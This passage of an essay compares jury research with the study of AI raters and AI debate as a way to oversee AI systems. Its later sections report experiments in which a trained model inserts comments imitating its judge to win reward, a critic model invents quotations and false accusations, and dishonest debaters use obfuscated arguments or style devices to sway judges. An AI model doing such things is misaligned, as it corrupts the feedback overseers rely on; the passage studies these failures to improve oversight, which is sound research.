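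By these estimates, the judges were slightly more accurate than the juries overall, but they would have convicted 37% of the defendants who were not guilty, while the juries convicted 25%. The standard errors are 9 and 7 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The four courts were not a random sample, and Spencer warns against applying the numbers to other trials.

Shared errors also remain a problem. The model assumes that the judge's and jury's verdicts are independent given the defendant's true status and the two ratings of the evidence. Spencer acknowledges that strong but misleading evidence breaks this assumption. If a confident witness misidentifies an innocent man, the man will look guilty to both judge and jury, and the model will probably count him as guilty.

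"Guilty" is ambiguous here too, since it can mean that the defendant committed the crime or that the prosecution proved it to the legal standard. When the evidence is weak, a jury that acquits someone who committed the crime is wrong in the first sense but right in the second.

Spencer recommends finding a second opinion at least as accurate as the jury's, perhaps from a retired judge or another expert. In medical disputes, physicians can provide it.

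### Malpractice verdicts and physicians' reviews

In a malpractice trial, jurors must usually decide whether a doctor's care fell below the profession's standard, and they hear experts who disagree about it. Physicians who review the same claim can judge the care themselves instead of relying on whichever expert is more convincing.

Taragin and colleagues published one of the largest comparisons in 1992, using a New Jersey insurer's records. When a claim arrived, the insurer asked physicians to rate the care as defensible, indefensible or unclear. *Doctors & Juries* (2007), by the law professor Philip Peters, reviewed seven studies that compared jury verdicts with expert opinions. The New Jersey figures below come from an excerpt of Peters's work in Day on Torts' *Surprise! Juries Favor Doctors*, and the ranges come from ABA Journal's *Opening Statements*.

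| Reviewers' view of the patient's claim | Patients won, New Jersey | Patients won, Peters's review |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (care was defensible) | 21% | 10–20% |
| Unclear | 30% | 20–30% |
| Strong (care was indefensible) | 42% | 50% |

Juries responded to the quality of the care. Patients with strong claims won two to five times as often as patients with weak ones. This is good evidence that verdicts depend on more than sympathy or which expert is more impressive.

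The errors mostly favored the doctors, contrary to what many physicians believe. Juries agreed with the independent reviewers in more than 80% of the weak claims but only about half of the strong ones. Peters also concludes that defendants and their experts were better than plaintiffs and their experts at persuading juries to go against the reviewers. KevinMD's *An against-the-grain study suggesting that health courts actually would be tougher* (2007) quotes him as saying that the battle of experts is "more likely to shelter negligent physicians" than to produce unjustified awards.

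The burden of proof probably explains part of this. In several of the mock trials, hearing opposing experts led jurors to doubt both experts, and in a malpractice trial such doubt favors the doctor. Jurors may also simply trust doctors. The verdicts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The malpractice figures show why a single agreement rate is a poor measure of a lay judge. Suppose a quarter of the claims at trial are strong, and that patients win 50% of the strong claims and 15% of the weak ones. The verdicts would match the reviewers' opinions 76% of the time. But a jury that always found for the doctor, without listening to any evidence, would match them 75% of the time. The real juries differ from that jury because they find for patients 35 percentage points more often when the claim is strong than when it is weak.

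That gap corresponds to p − q in the calculation for AI raters. If a verdict for the doctor counts as approval of the care, juries approve good care about 85% of the time and bad care about 50% of the time. A system trained on such approval would still be rewarded more often for being right than for being wrong, but about half of its errors would be approved too.

### Why the claims that reach trial are not typical

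The reviewers' opinions are a better standard than the judge's, but they can be wrong. Physicians may judge colleagues leniently, or too harshly when they know the patient was badly hurt. The New Jersey reviewers also rated claims as they came in, before the lawyers had gathered all the evidence a jury would hear.

These errors matter mainly because the claims juries hear are far from a random sample. Hannaford and colleagues report that courts resolve fewer than 6% of civil cases by trial, and that juries decide less than a third of those. Studdert and colleagues (2006) had physicians review 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five insurers, 15% of which had ended in a trial verdict. Patients won 21% of those verdicts, while insurers paid something in 61% of the claims that ended without a verdict.

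An insurer that knows its doctor was at fault has good reason to settle. Taragin and colleagues found that patients received a payment in 91% of the claims that reviewers had rated indefensible. The few such claims that went to trial were therefore ones the insurer thought it could win, perhaps because it knew something the reviewers did not.

A made-up example shows how much settlements can distort the comparison between juries and reviewers. Suppose reviewers rate 100 claims as strong and are right about 90 of them. The insurer settles 85 of those 90 and takes the other 5 to trial, along with the 10 that the reviewers got wrong. A jury that never made a mistake would find for the patient in 5 of the 15 trials. If the reviewers' ratings were taken as correct, the jury would seem to have rejected two thirds of the strong claims it heard.

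The same can happen with weak claims. A patient's lawyer, who is usually paid only if the patient wins, will drop most of them and keep those that turn out stronger than they first seemed. Some of the 10–20% of weak claims that succeeded may therefore have deserved to. Both effects make juries look less accurate than they are, and nobody can calculate by how much without knowing why each claim reached trial.

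In Studdert and colleagues' study, patients received nothing in 72% of the claims where reviewers found an injury but no error, and received a payment in 73% of the claims where an error had caused the injury. These results do not support an argument that a Cato Institute article attributes to critics of malpractice lawsuits, that insurers fear juries so much that they settle virtually every claim involving a serious injury, regardless of merit.

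Selection also makes it harder to compare juries with judges. *Snapshot of Justice* (2010), by the advocacy group Center for Justice & Democracy, cites Justice Department figures for 2005 in which patients won 22.7% of malpractice trials before juries and 50% of those before judges. Peters cites earlier studies with the same pattern as a reason to expect that specialized health courts would be harder on doctors than juries are. But few malpractice cases go to a judge alone, and both sides usually have to agree to it, so the cases judges heard may have been stronger to begin with.

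## Whether mock-jury experiments predict real juries

Studies of real verdicts cannot isolate the effect of an expert's credentials or of a missing control group in the expert's study. Nearly all the evidence on those points comes from experiments with mock jurors, which courts have often dismissed. In Lockhart v. McCree (1986), the Supreme Court discounted experiments suggesting that excluding opponents of the death penalty makes juries more likely to convict. *Jurors of the Absurd?* (Bornstein and McCabe, 2005) quotes one of the Court's reasons, that the participants were "not actual jurors sworn under oath to apply the law".

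Most mock-jury experiments look very different from a trial. Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, counted 113 of them in the first 20 years of the journal *Law and Human Behavior*. Students played the jurors in 65%, and 55% presented the trial in writing. Only two used live actors. Such experiments are still common. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*, published in 2025, lists three proposed standards: mock jurors should be eligible for jury service, come from the lists that courts use to summon jurors, and deliberate. Its own participants were students who decided alone, and they met only the first standard.

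Diamond argued in 1997 that mock-jury research lacked a theory of when cheap methods give misleading results. She recommended testing an idea first on students with short written trials, then repeating the test with adults from the community and a videotaped trial.

### Who takes part and what they see

Experiments that use students as mock jurors probably overstate how well real jurors follow science, because students have more education than the average juror and more recent practice at listening to lectures. Online participants could make jurors look worse than they are if they hurry.

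Bornstein found 26 studies that compared students with other adults. The two groups reached different verdicts in five, usually with students more lenient. If the groups never differed, chance would produce five or more significant results out of 26 only about 1% of the time, so some of the differences are probably real. In 2017 Bornstein and several coauthors pooled 53 studies with 17,716 participants. Students and other adults did not differ in guilty verdicts or damages, and their differences in sentences and liability were small or inconsistent.

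For research on experts, it matters more whether a flawed study or an impressive résumé affects students as much as it affects other adults. Only two of Bornstein's 26 studies found that something in the trial affected students and other adults differently, but such differences are hard to detect. An experiment just large enough to detect a 10-point gap between two versions of the testimony would need four times as many people to detect that the gap was 10 points wider for one group than for the other.

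One of the two exceptions suggests that students may be worse than real jurors at using evidence, despite their education. Experienced jurors responded more than students did to whether an eyewitness had searched through mugshots and whether a weapon had been present. Eight other factors affected both groups about equally.

Mock-jury experiments that use written summaries leave out the expert's voice and face, so they should understate the effects of confidence and likeability. Chaiken and Eagly found in 1983 that likeable speakers were more persuasive on video and dislikeable ones in writing. Readers can also reread difficult testimony, so these experiments may overstate how much jurors understand. In 2010 Pezdek and two coauthors found that people thought an expert on eyewitness memory was clearer and more useful when they read the testimony than when they watched it. The difference largely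 disappeared with a livelier expert.

The medium seems to matter less for verdicts. Of the 11 studies that Bornstein found, three reported a difference. Two of those three found more convictions with the more realistic version, and one found fewer.

### One change in a close case

Most experiments change one or two features of a short, evenly balanced case, because a one-sided case would produce the same verdict whatever the researchers changed. This should exaggerate the effect of everything they test, such as a credential, a friendly manner or a planted flaw. A real juror hears the expert's résumé among days of other testimony, and the rest of the evidence may point clearly one way. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (Curley, Munro and Dror, 2022) describes an experiment in which jurors' existing biases influenced them when the evidence was ambiguous but not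 when it favored the prosecution.

Researchers also often ask mock jurors to rate guilt on a scale, which no court does. A scale can detect shifts in opinion that are too small to change a vote. Curley and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 34 studies with 7,397 participants, which found a small racial bias in mock jurors' decisions. The bias was stronger when participants received no instructions from a judge, and when they used a continuous scale instead of choosing between guilty and not guilty. How much an expert's manner shifts ratings on a 100-point scale is therefore a poor guide to how many verdicts it would change.

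### Deciding alone with nothing at stake

Mock jurors who do not deliberate should do worse than juries at judging experts, because nobody corrects their mistakes. They should also seem more biased. According to Curley and colleagues, one questionnaire about attitudes to crime and the courts explained 11.6% of the variation in mock jurors' verdicts before deliberation and 6.1% afterwards. A newer questionnaire explained 21% before and 15% afterwards.

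However, deliberation seldom overturns the majority's initial preference. Bornstein and McCabe cite a review of research from 1955 to 1999, which estimated that this happens in about one trial in ten. Individual votes before deliberation should therefore predict most group verdicts. But deliberation may matter more when a case depends on expert testimony. In the experiment by Salerno and colleagues, jurors distinguished the strong rat study from the weak one only after deliberating.

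Even when mock jurors deliberate, their verdict won't send anyone to prison. Bornstein and McCabe point out that people tend to reason more carefully when they must justify a decision to others, so mock jurors may make less effort and rely more on surface cues than real jurors do. They found only five experiments that directly tested the effect of stakes.

Diamond and Zeisel reported the only one of these experiments set in a courthouse in 1974. Two extra juries sat through each of ten criminal trials in a federal court in Illinois, knowing that their verdicts would not count. They tended to convict more often than the real juries. But the extra juries consisted of people whom the lawyers had rejected or never questioned, so something other than the stakes may explain the difference.

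The other four experiments led some students to believe they were deciding a real case against a student accused of cheating or vandalism. One found more convictions when students thought the case was real, one found no difference, and in two the effect depended on other features of the case. In a plagiarism case, for instance, mitigating testimony led to lighter penalties only among students who thought their opinion might count. This suggests that mock jurors may respond too weakly to witness testimony. But only 30% of the students who were supposed to believe the plagiarism case was real had no doubts that it was. In an experiment about cheating on an exam, stronger evidence produced more convictions whether or not students thought the case was real.

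None of the five experiments varied what an expert said. Low stakes probably make mock jurors somewhat lazier, but nobody has measured how much this changes their response to expert testimony.

### Small and unpublished studies

Deliberation makes experiments more realistic but also much smaller, because each jury produces only one verdict. For one experiment, *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) recruited 300 people and ended up with 49 usable juries. If those juries were split evenly between two versions of a trial, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the share of verdicts for one side differed by more than 35 percentage points.

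Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose an expert's credentials shift ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, and 15 people see each version of the trial, roughly as many as in the PCB experiment. Only about one such experiment in eight will find a statistically significant difference, and any that does will report a shift of at least 0.75. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will think the effect is more than twice its true size. Dennis Devine's book *Jury Decision Making* suggests perhaps half of all jury studies never reached publication.

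Many published results in psychology have been hard to repeat. When researchers redid 100 published experiments, they reported in 2015 that 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. In 2016 a group of laboratories repeated an experiment that supports the dual-process account of persuasion, and did not find that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of arguments. Petty and two coauthors did find this pattern in 2017, after revising the materials. The theory may well be right, but a single mock-jury experiment that fits it is weak evidence.

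### Why field studies cannot replace simulations

Real trials avoid artificial conditions, but nobody knows the right verdict in most of them, and researchers cannot randomly choose which juries hear a flawed study. Judges let Heuer and Penrod randomize note-taking because it seemed unlikely to hurt either side, but they would not let anyone introduce a confound into a plaintiff's evidence. Bornstein and McCabe observe that researchers could test the effect of stakes by telling some real jurors that their verdicts were hypothetical, but that this would be plainly unjust.

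Shadow juries, like the extra juries in Illinois, are a compromise between mock juries and real ones. *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, an article about the problems of jury research in Britain, proposes that more researchers use them. Oxford researchers used them in 30 trials about half a century ago, and a more recent study in Korea used them too. Researchers could give extra instructions or materials to some shadow juries and not to others. The method would show how often juries that hear the same evidence disagree, though not which verdict is right.

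The dispute about jurors' competence is partly a dispute about these methods. Hans, Lempert and Diamond, who think well of jurors, rely mainly on evidence from real trials, including the Arizona recordings. Kovera, McAuliff and Cooper, who doubt that jurors can judge science, rely mainly on simulations.

British researchers disagree in the same way about whether jurors believe rape myths, which are false beliefs about matters such as how victims behave. A team that surveyed jurors after real trials reported that hardly any believed them, while a review of mock-jury research found "overwhelming evidence" that jurors do. *Mock Juries, Real Trials* points out that jurors answering a survey may give the answers they think are acceptable, and that only 2 of the 28 experiments in the review that tested for reluctance to convict included deliberation. The Scottish Government relied on the mock-jury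 research when it proposed a pilot of judge-only rape trials, a plan it later dropped.

Not all mock-jury research reflects badly on juries. Diamond and Casper's *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* reports a simulated price-fixing case in which complex expert testimony did not overpower mock jurors. Bornstein and Edie Greene, who have both run many simulations, conclude in an article also called *Jury Decision Making* that juries generally do a good job.

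The two methods also measure different things. Field studies mostly test whether verdicts follow the evidence as a whole, while simulations test whether a person notices a particular flaw. Whether to keep civil juries should depend mostly on how they decide ordinary cases. But the few cases that depend on spotting a particular flaw are more relevant to whether lay people can judge an argument that is beyond them, and simulations are the main evidence on those cases.

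### Mock jurors and AI raters

AI raters often work under the same conditions that make mock jurors poor stand-ins for real juries, so mock jurors probably resemble raters more than they resemble real jurors. This is an inference, since none of these experiments included AI raters. A typical rater reads alone, for minutes instead of days, then picks an answer or marks a scale. Nobody argues with the rater before the rating counts, and the rating doesn't decide a defendant's case. Raters are also volunteers, like mock jurors, whereas 87% of jurors in England and Wales would have preferred not to serve, according to research that *Mock Juries, Real Trials* cites.

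Some objections to the experiments therefore matter much less for raters. If people rely more on credentials or miss more flaws when they read alone, experiments on solitary readers may exaggerate these weaknesses in juries but still describe raters fairly well.

Shifts on a rating scale also matter more in AI training than in court. Suppose a confident tone leads raters to prefer an otherwise equal answer 55% of the time instead of 50%. A shift that small would rarely change a trial's outcome. In AI training, under the Bradley–Terry formula, it gives confident answers about 0.2 points more reward, which the system can gain on every question.

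Raters whom developers train and pay resemble mock jurors less. Mock jurors decide one case and usually never learn whether they were right. Raters may judge hundreds of answers under written guidelines, and may be able to look things up. Developers can include questions with known answers, pay more for accuracy and drop raters who do badly. They can also require written reasons that a reviewer will read, which should make raters think more carefully, as people do when they have to justify themselves. Experience may teach raters to recognize a system's usual mistakes, but the volume of work may also make them tired and careless.

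These checks work best on questions that someone can already answer. A developer can measure how often a rater catches a wrong date or a faulty calculation, and can train the rater to catch more. When nobody available can verify an answer, the developer can't pay raters for accuracy or give them feedback on whether they were right. Even an experienced rater may then be in much the same position as a mock juror reading about a confounded study for the first time.

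## What happened when lay people judged AI debaters and advisers

Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal for AI debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If they are right, an AI trained by debating a copy of itself will win most often by telling the truth. For that to happen, the opponent must find the flaw in a false argument and the lay judge must recognize it. Trials depend on the same two abilities, and the courtroom experiments found weaknesses in both.

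### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

The claim is easiest to defend when the judge can check the last step of an argument. Irving and colleagues describe two debaters, Alice and Bob, who disagree about how many prime numbers there are up to some large limit, say a trillion. Alice states the total and the number of primes in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two halves add up to the total. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue. After about 40 splits only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. With some addition and one easy test, the judge has settled a question that nobody could answer by counting on paper.

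Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, has a general version of this result. A judge limited to fast calculations can check answers to problems in the class NP, where every correct answer has a short proof. If two debaters argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games with a limited number of turns.

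Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and debaters do not play perfectly. Bob also has to know which half is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can construct an obfuscated argument, in which the opponent can only guess where the false step is. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 steps and one is false. Bob may know that her conclusion is wrong, but if he has to guess at each of ten splits, he will find the false step in about one debate in a thousand. In the others, the judge checks a true step and sides with Alice. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also warns that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer in some debates.

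Irving and colleagues tested debate only on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw six pixels of each picture, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs chose the pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not make up false ones.

### Debates about a hidden story

Early experiments with people used long texts instead of pictures. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues showed people short debates about hard reading-comprehension questions, but the debates did not make their answers more accurate.

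Michael and colleagues ran longer debates. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the debaters had read. Each turn, a debater could reveal up to 250 characters of the story, which the software marked as genuine quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. Nineteen people, 12 of them from a university debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where they heard from only one adviser.

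The judges' mistakes suggest that debate would work better with more skilled debaters, while consultancy would work worse with more skilled advisers. In 46% of the wrong decisions after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the wrong decisions after consultancies, the adviser had obscured the evidence, which a better adviser would do more often. But when the language model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

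According to Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. By contrast, Wen and colleagues found that same year that training a single model on human approval raised approval but not correctness. Persuasive skill may be less dangerous when both sides in a debate have it.

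An opponent in these debates could help just by quoting something the other side had left out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the text. In court, it also matters whether an opposing expert adds information or criticizes what jurors have already heard. In Lempert's asbestos trial, a defense expert could have supplied the missing fact that the disease does not always get worse. Mock jurors gained much less when an opposing expert criticized a study whose methods they had already heard described.

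### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They kept 507 responses from people recruited online, and used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, as both debaters. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and exascale computers. Each debater defended one of two statements. For example, one debater argued that the United States had constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other argued that the government had funded research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable.

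Carro and colleagues first asked participants what they believed about the general topic, because someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will tend to choose the false statement about them. They made sure that roughly half of the participants held the wrong belief. Participants then chose a statement, read three rounds of debate with at most 100 words per speech, and chose again. In the consultancy experiment, participants questioned a single copy of the model instead of reading a debate.

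| What participants did | Decisions | Right at the start | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Judged a debate alone | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Judged a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Judged a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
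| Judged a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three judges | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one.

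An accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and with 92 people the true figure could be from about 47% to 68%. The 16-point gain looks large partly because this group started so low. Participants with the wrong general belief were right 20% of the time before the debate and 44% after it, which is still worse than guessing.

The two discussion experiments provide a better estimate, because their participants also read a debate and chose again before talking to anyone. Across the 324 people who did this, the share choosing the right statement rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 switching to the right statement and 25 to the wrong one. Debate therefore probably raised accuracy by about ten points.

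The debaters were not superhuman, and they argued about facts anyone could have looked up. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them. Their results are weak evidence of how people would judge debaters who know things no person knows.

In the most comparable jury studies, opposing experts often make mock jurors doubt both sides. Judges in the AI debate experiments could not respond that way, because they had to choose one of two statements and had no burden of proof to settle doubtful cases. The experiments therefore show which argument people find stronger when they must choose, but not how much they trust it.

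Confidence is a partial substitute for that missing measure. After consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell slightly, which agrees with Saks's warning about one-sided expert testimony. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. Among judges who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. A developer could keep only the confident ratings, but it would then have far fewer ratings to use.

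### What a single adviser does to trust

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose judges who already had strong opinions. They screened 650 people and selected 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of it. These 68 judges assessed 121 claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. They could question the debaters and advisers, which were copies of GPT-4o that cited reference sources.

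Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Carro and colleagues' experiments showed a similar pattern, although they used different topics and models and their judges had different prior beliefs. The skeptical judges fit this pattern slightly less well, because they improved in both setups and their five-point advantage from debate could easily be chance.

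Based on the published figures, judges favored the adviser's answer 62% of the time when it was right and 39% of the time when it was wrong before the conversation, and 84% and 63% of the time afterwards. The adviser therefore raised approval of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, leaving a gap of a little over 20 points between them. This general increase in trust is the opposite of the general skepticism that opposing experts produced in mock juries, and it is no more useful for training. When a wrong adviser contradicted a judge who had started out right, the judge ended up wrong about half the time.

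Judges were also badly overconfident after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared distance between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, so after talking to an adviser, judges would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

### Style in a debate

An opponent can point out a debater's errors, but it is less clear whether this keeps the judge from being swayed by presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using debates about four short detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a structure meant to make first impressions stick. Each of 369 people read one debate and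 chose a suspect.

These devices moved choices by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether or not that side was right. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The result is therefore consistent with the mock-jury evidence that surface cues matter, but it does not confirm the PCB experiment's finding that jargon in particular can persuade. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six AI models in a pretest. This probably makes the effect larger than it would be for jargon or length chosen at random, but training on approval would also select for devices that work.

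Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a device. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair of stories may have been harder. Mock jurors tend to miss confounds like this one. Overall, judges were right only about half the time. The researchers had made the task hard by making the wrong answer the innocent suspect whom most readers of each story had suspected.

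Participants who explained their choice by referring to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Jurors in the Arizona recordings showed the same tendency in their cross-checking questions. Nobody has yet tested whether telling judges to look for such evidence makes them more accurate. The participants who did so unprompted may have been right more often just because they read more carefully.

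### Votes and discussions among people

Carro and colleagues' best results came from groups that never met. They took people who had judged the same debate separately, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and counted each group's votes. If each judge is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3a² − 2a³.

About 59% of the people in the experiments that supplied these votes were right after reading a debate. The formula therefore predicts 63% for the groups, close to the observed 62.5%. Weighting votes by confidence raised the observed figure to 65.3%, a difference of two groups out of 72. The gain from adding judges was modest because individual judges were only slightly better than chance.

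Discussion did not make people more accurate. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Of 127 people, one fewer was right after the discussion than before it. Average confidence, however, rose over the experiment to 71 out of 100.

This conflicts with the experiment by Salerno and colleagues, where deliberation helped jurors recognize the stronger study. Their juries were larger, had more time and included people chosen because they enjoy effortful thinking, so someone was more likely to understand the studies and explain them to the others. The discussions of AI debates are closer to the DNA experiment by Dann and colleagues, where deliberation raised scores only slightly. Participants in the AI debate chats knew little about the topics, so often nobody had better information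 to share.

### AI judges in place of people

People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate in a long training run. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI systems to judge the next generation. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's ratings replace human ones.

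AI judges responded to debate less consistently than people did. When Carro and colleagues gave their judges no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. These models started with much more knowledge than the human judges, so they had less to gain. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, better than the human judges.

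Elasky and colleagues identified conditions that may explain such differences. In their experiments, one model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Opposing experts in mock trials seldom produced this kind of sensitivity.

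In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge stopped checking. In consultancy, one small judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic added, that share fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge treated the criticism as testimony to summarize. Mock jurors likewise did better when a second expert showed them why a flaw mattered than when the expert merely disagreed. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent in every pairing, so the experiment can't show whether one of them would be enough.

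Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. If this also holds for people, a rater could read one independent critique instead of a whole debate. Replacing the critic with a second adviser that defended its own answer did not produce the same benefit.

### Panels of AI judges

Using more AI judges helps less than using more people. Carro and colleagues created panels of three or seven AI judges, gave some of them a false belief about the topic, and let them discuss the debate. In panels of three copies of one model, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of judges in the majority. When the researchers required consensus, 54% of the minority and 5% of the majority changed their answer, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

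The first majority usually prevails in human juries too. Hans still favors requiring unanimous verdicts, but requiring agreement did harm in these panels. Twelve strangers may gain more from being forced to listen to each other than three copies of one model do.

Diversity seems to have helped the AI panels, as it did the mock juries that Hans cites. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the difference could have come from the models or the personalities.

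Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how much AI judges share errors when they simply vote on which of two answers is better. They asked the same model several times and estimated the correlation between its errors, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that they are identical. It was about 0.95 for one family of models and 0.7 for another. In general, the average of K votes with correlation ρ is about as informative as

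K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are therefore worth about 1.3 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.95 they are worth barely more than one. For the smallest model, moving from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining models from different families did not make the errors independent either.

Agreement between judge and jury is weak evidence of accuracy for the same reason, although trials at least bring in new people each time.

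### Training with an opponent

In all the experiments so far where an opponent helped the judge, the models had not trained against that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. In the simplest version, the model, playing Alice, submitted a solution and received a reward if the judge accepted it.

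Alice's accuracy rose at first, then fell while her reward kept rising, a worse outcome than in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. She learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training she did this almost every time. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became superficial.

In the debate version, a second copy of the same model, Bob, criticized each solution and was rewarded when the judge rejected it. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy no longer collapsed after its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Avoiding the collapse matters more than the small gain of two points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

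Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favored attacking them, and by late in training he rarely conceded. The employment lawyers in Kovera's research also objected indiscriminately to the other side's experts. Bob pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the weaker judge, although her replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

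Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defense attorney who must make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that he may lie, since developers would discard his speeches and keep only Alice's solutions. But they admit that many of his arguments were superficial, such as a demand in bold type that the judge reject a "catastrophic" error. Unsupported accusations also swayed the mock jurors in Kassin and colleagues' experiment.

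The benefit depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a short limit can prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error, the kind a weak judge most needs help seeing.

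## Differences between a trial and AI training that limit the comparison

The word limit on Bob's critiques works like a rule of evidence, because it keeps out something that sways the judge for a bad reason. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has suggested borrowing such rules more widely for debates between AIs. American courts admit nearly any evidence that makes a disputed fact more or less probable, and many of the exceptions guard against jurors' weaknesses. A lawyer generally may not argue that a man committed a theft because he is the kind of person who steals, or attack a witness's honesty by pointing to the witness's religion. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

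O'Keefe sees two ways to use such rules. Developers could train debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could remove those arguments before the judge reads the debate. The mediator would have an advantage over a trial judge, because jurors have usually heard an improper question by the time a lawyer objects to it. In Kassin and colleagues' experiment, a lawyer's accusation hurt the expert even when the lawyer withdrew it.

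A mediator can easily enforce a specific rule, such as a ban on personal accusations or invented quotations, without understanding the subject. A standard like Rule 403 requires the mediator to estimate how much an argument is worth, which trial judges found hard when they screened flawed studies. Specific rules also leave debaters free to use style to persuade. Liu and colleagues told their debaters not to invent facts, use evidence from outside the detective story or add new evidence in their rebuttals, but jargon, length and the other devices still shifted people's choices.

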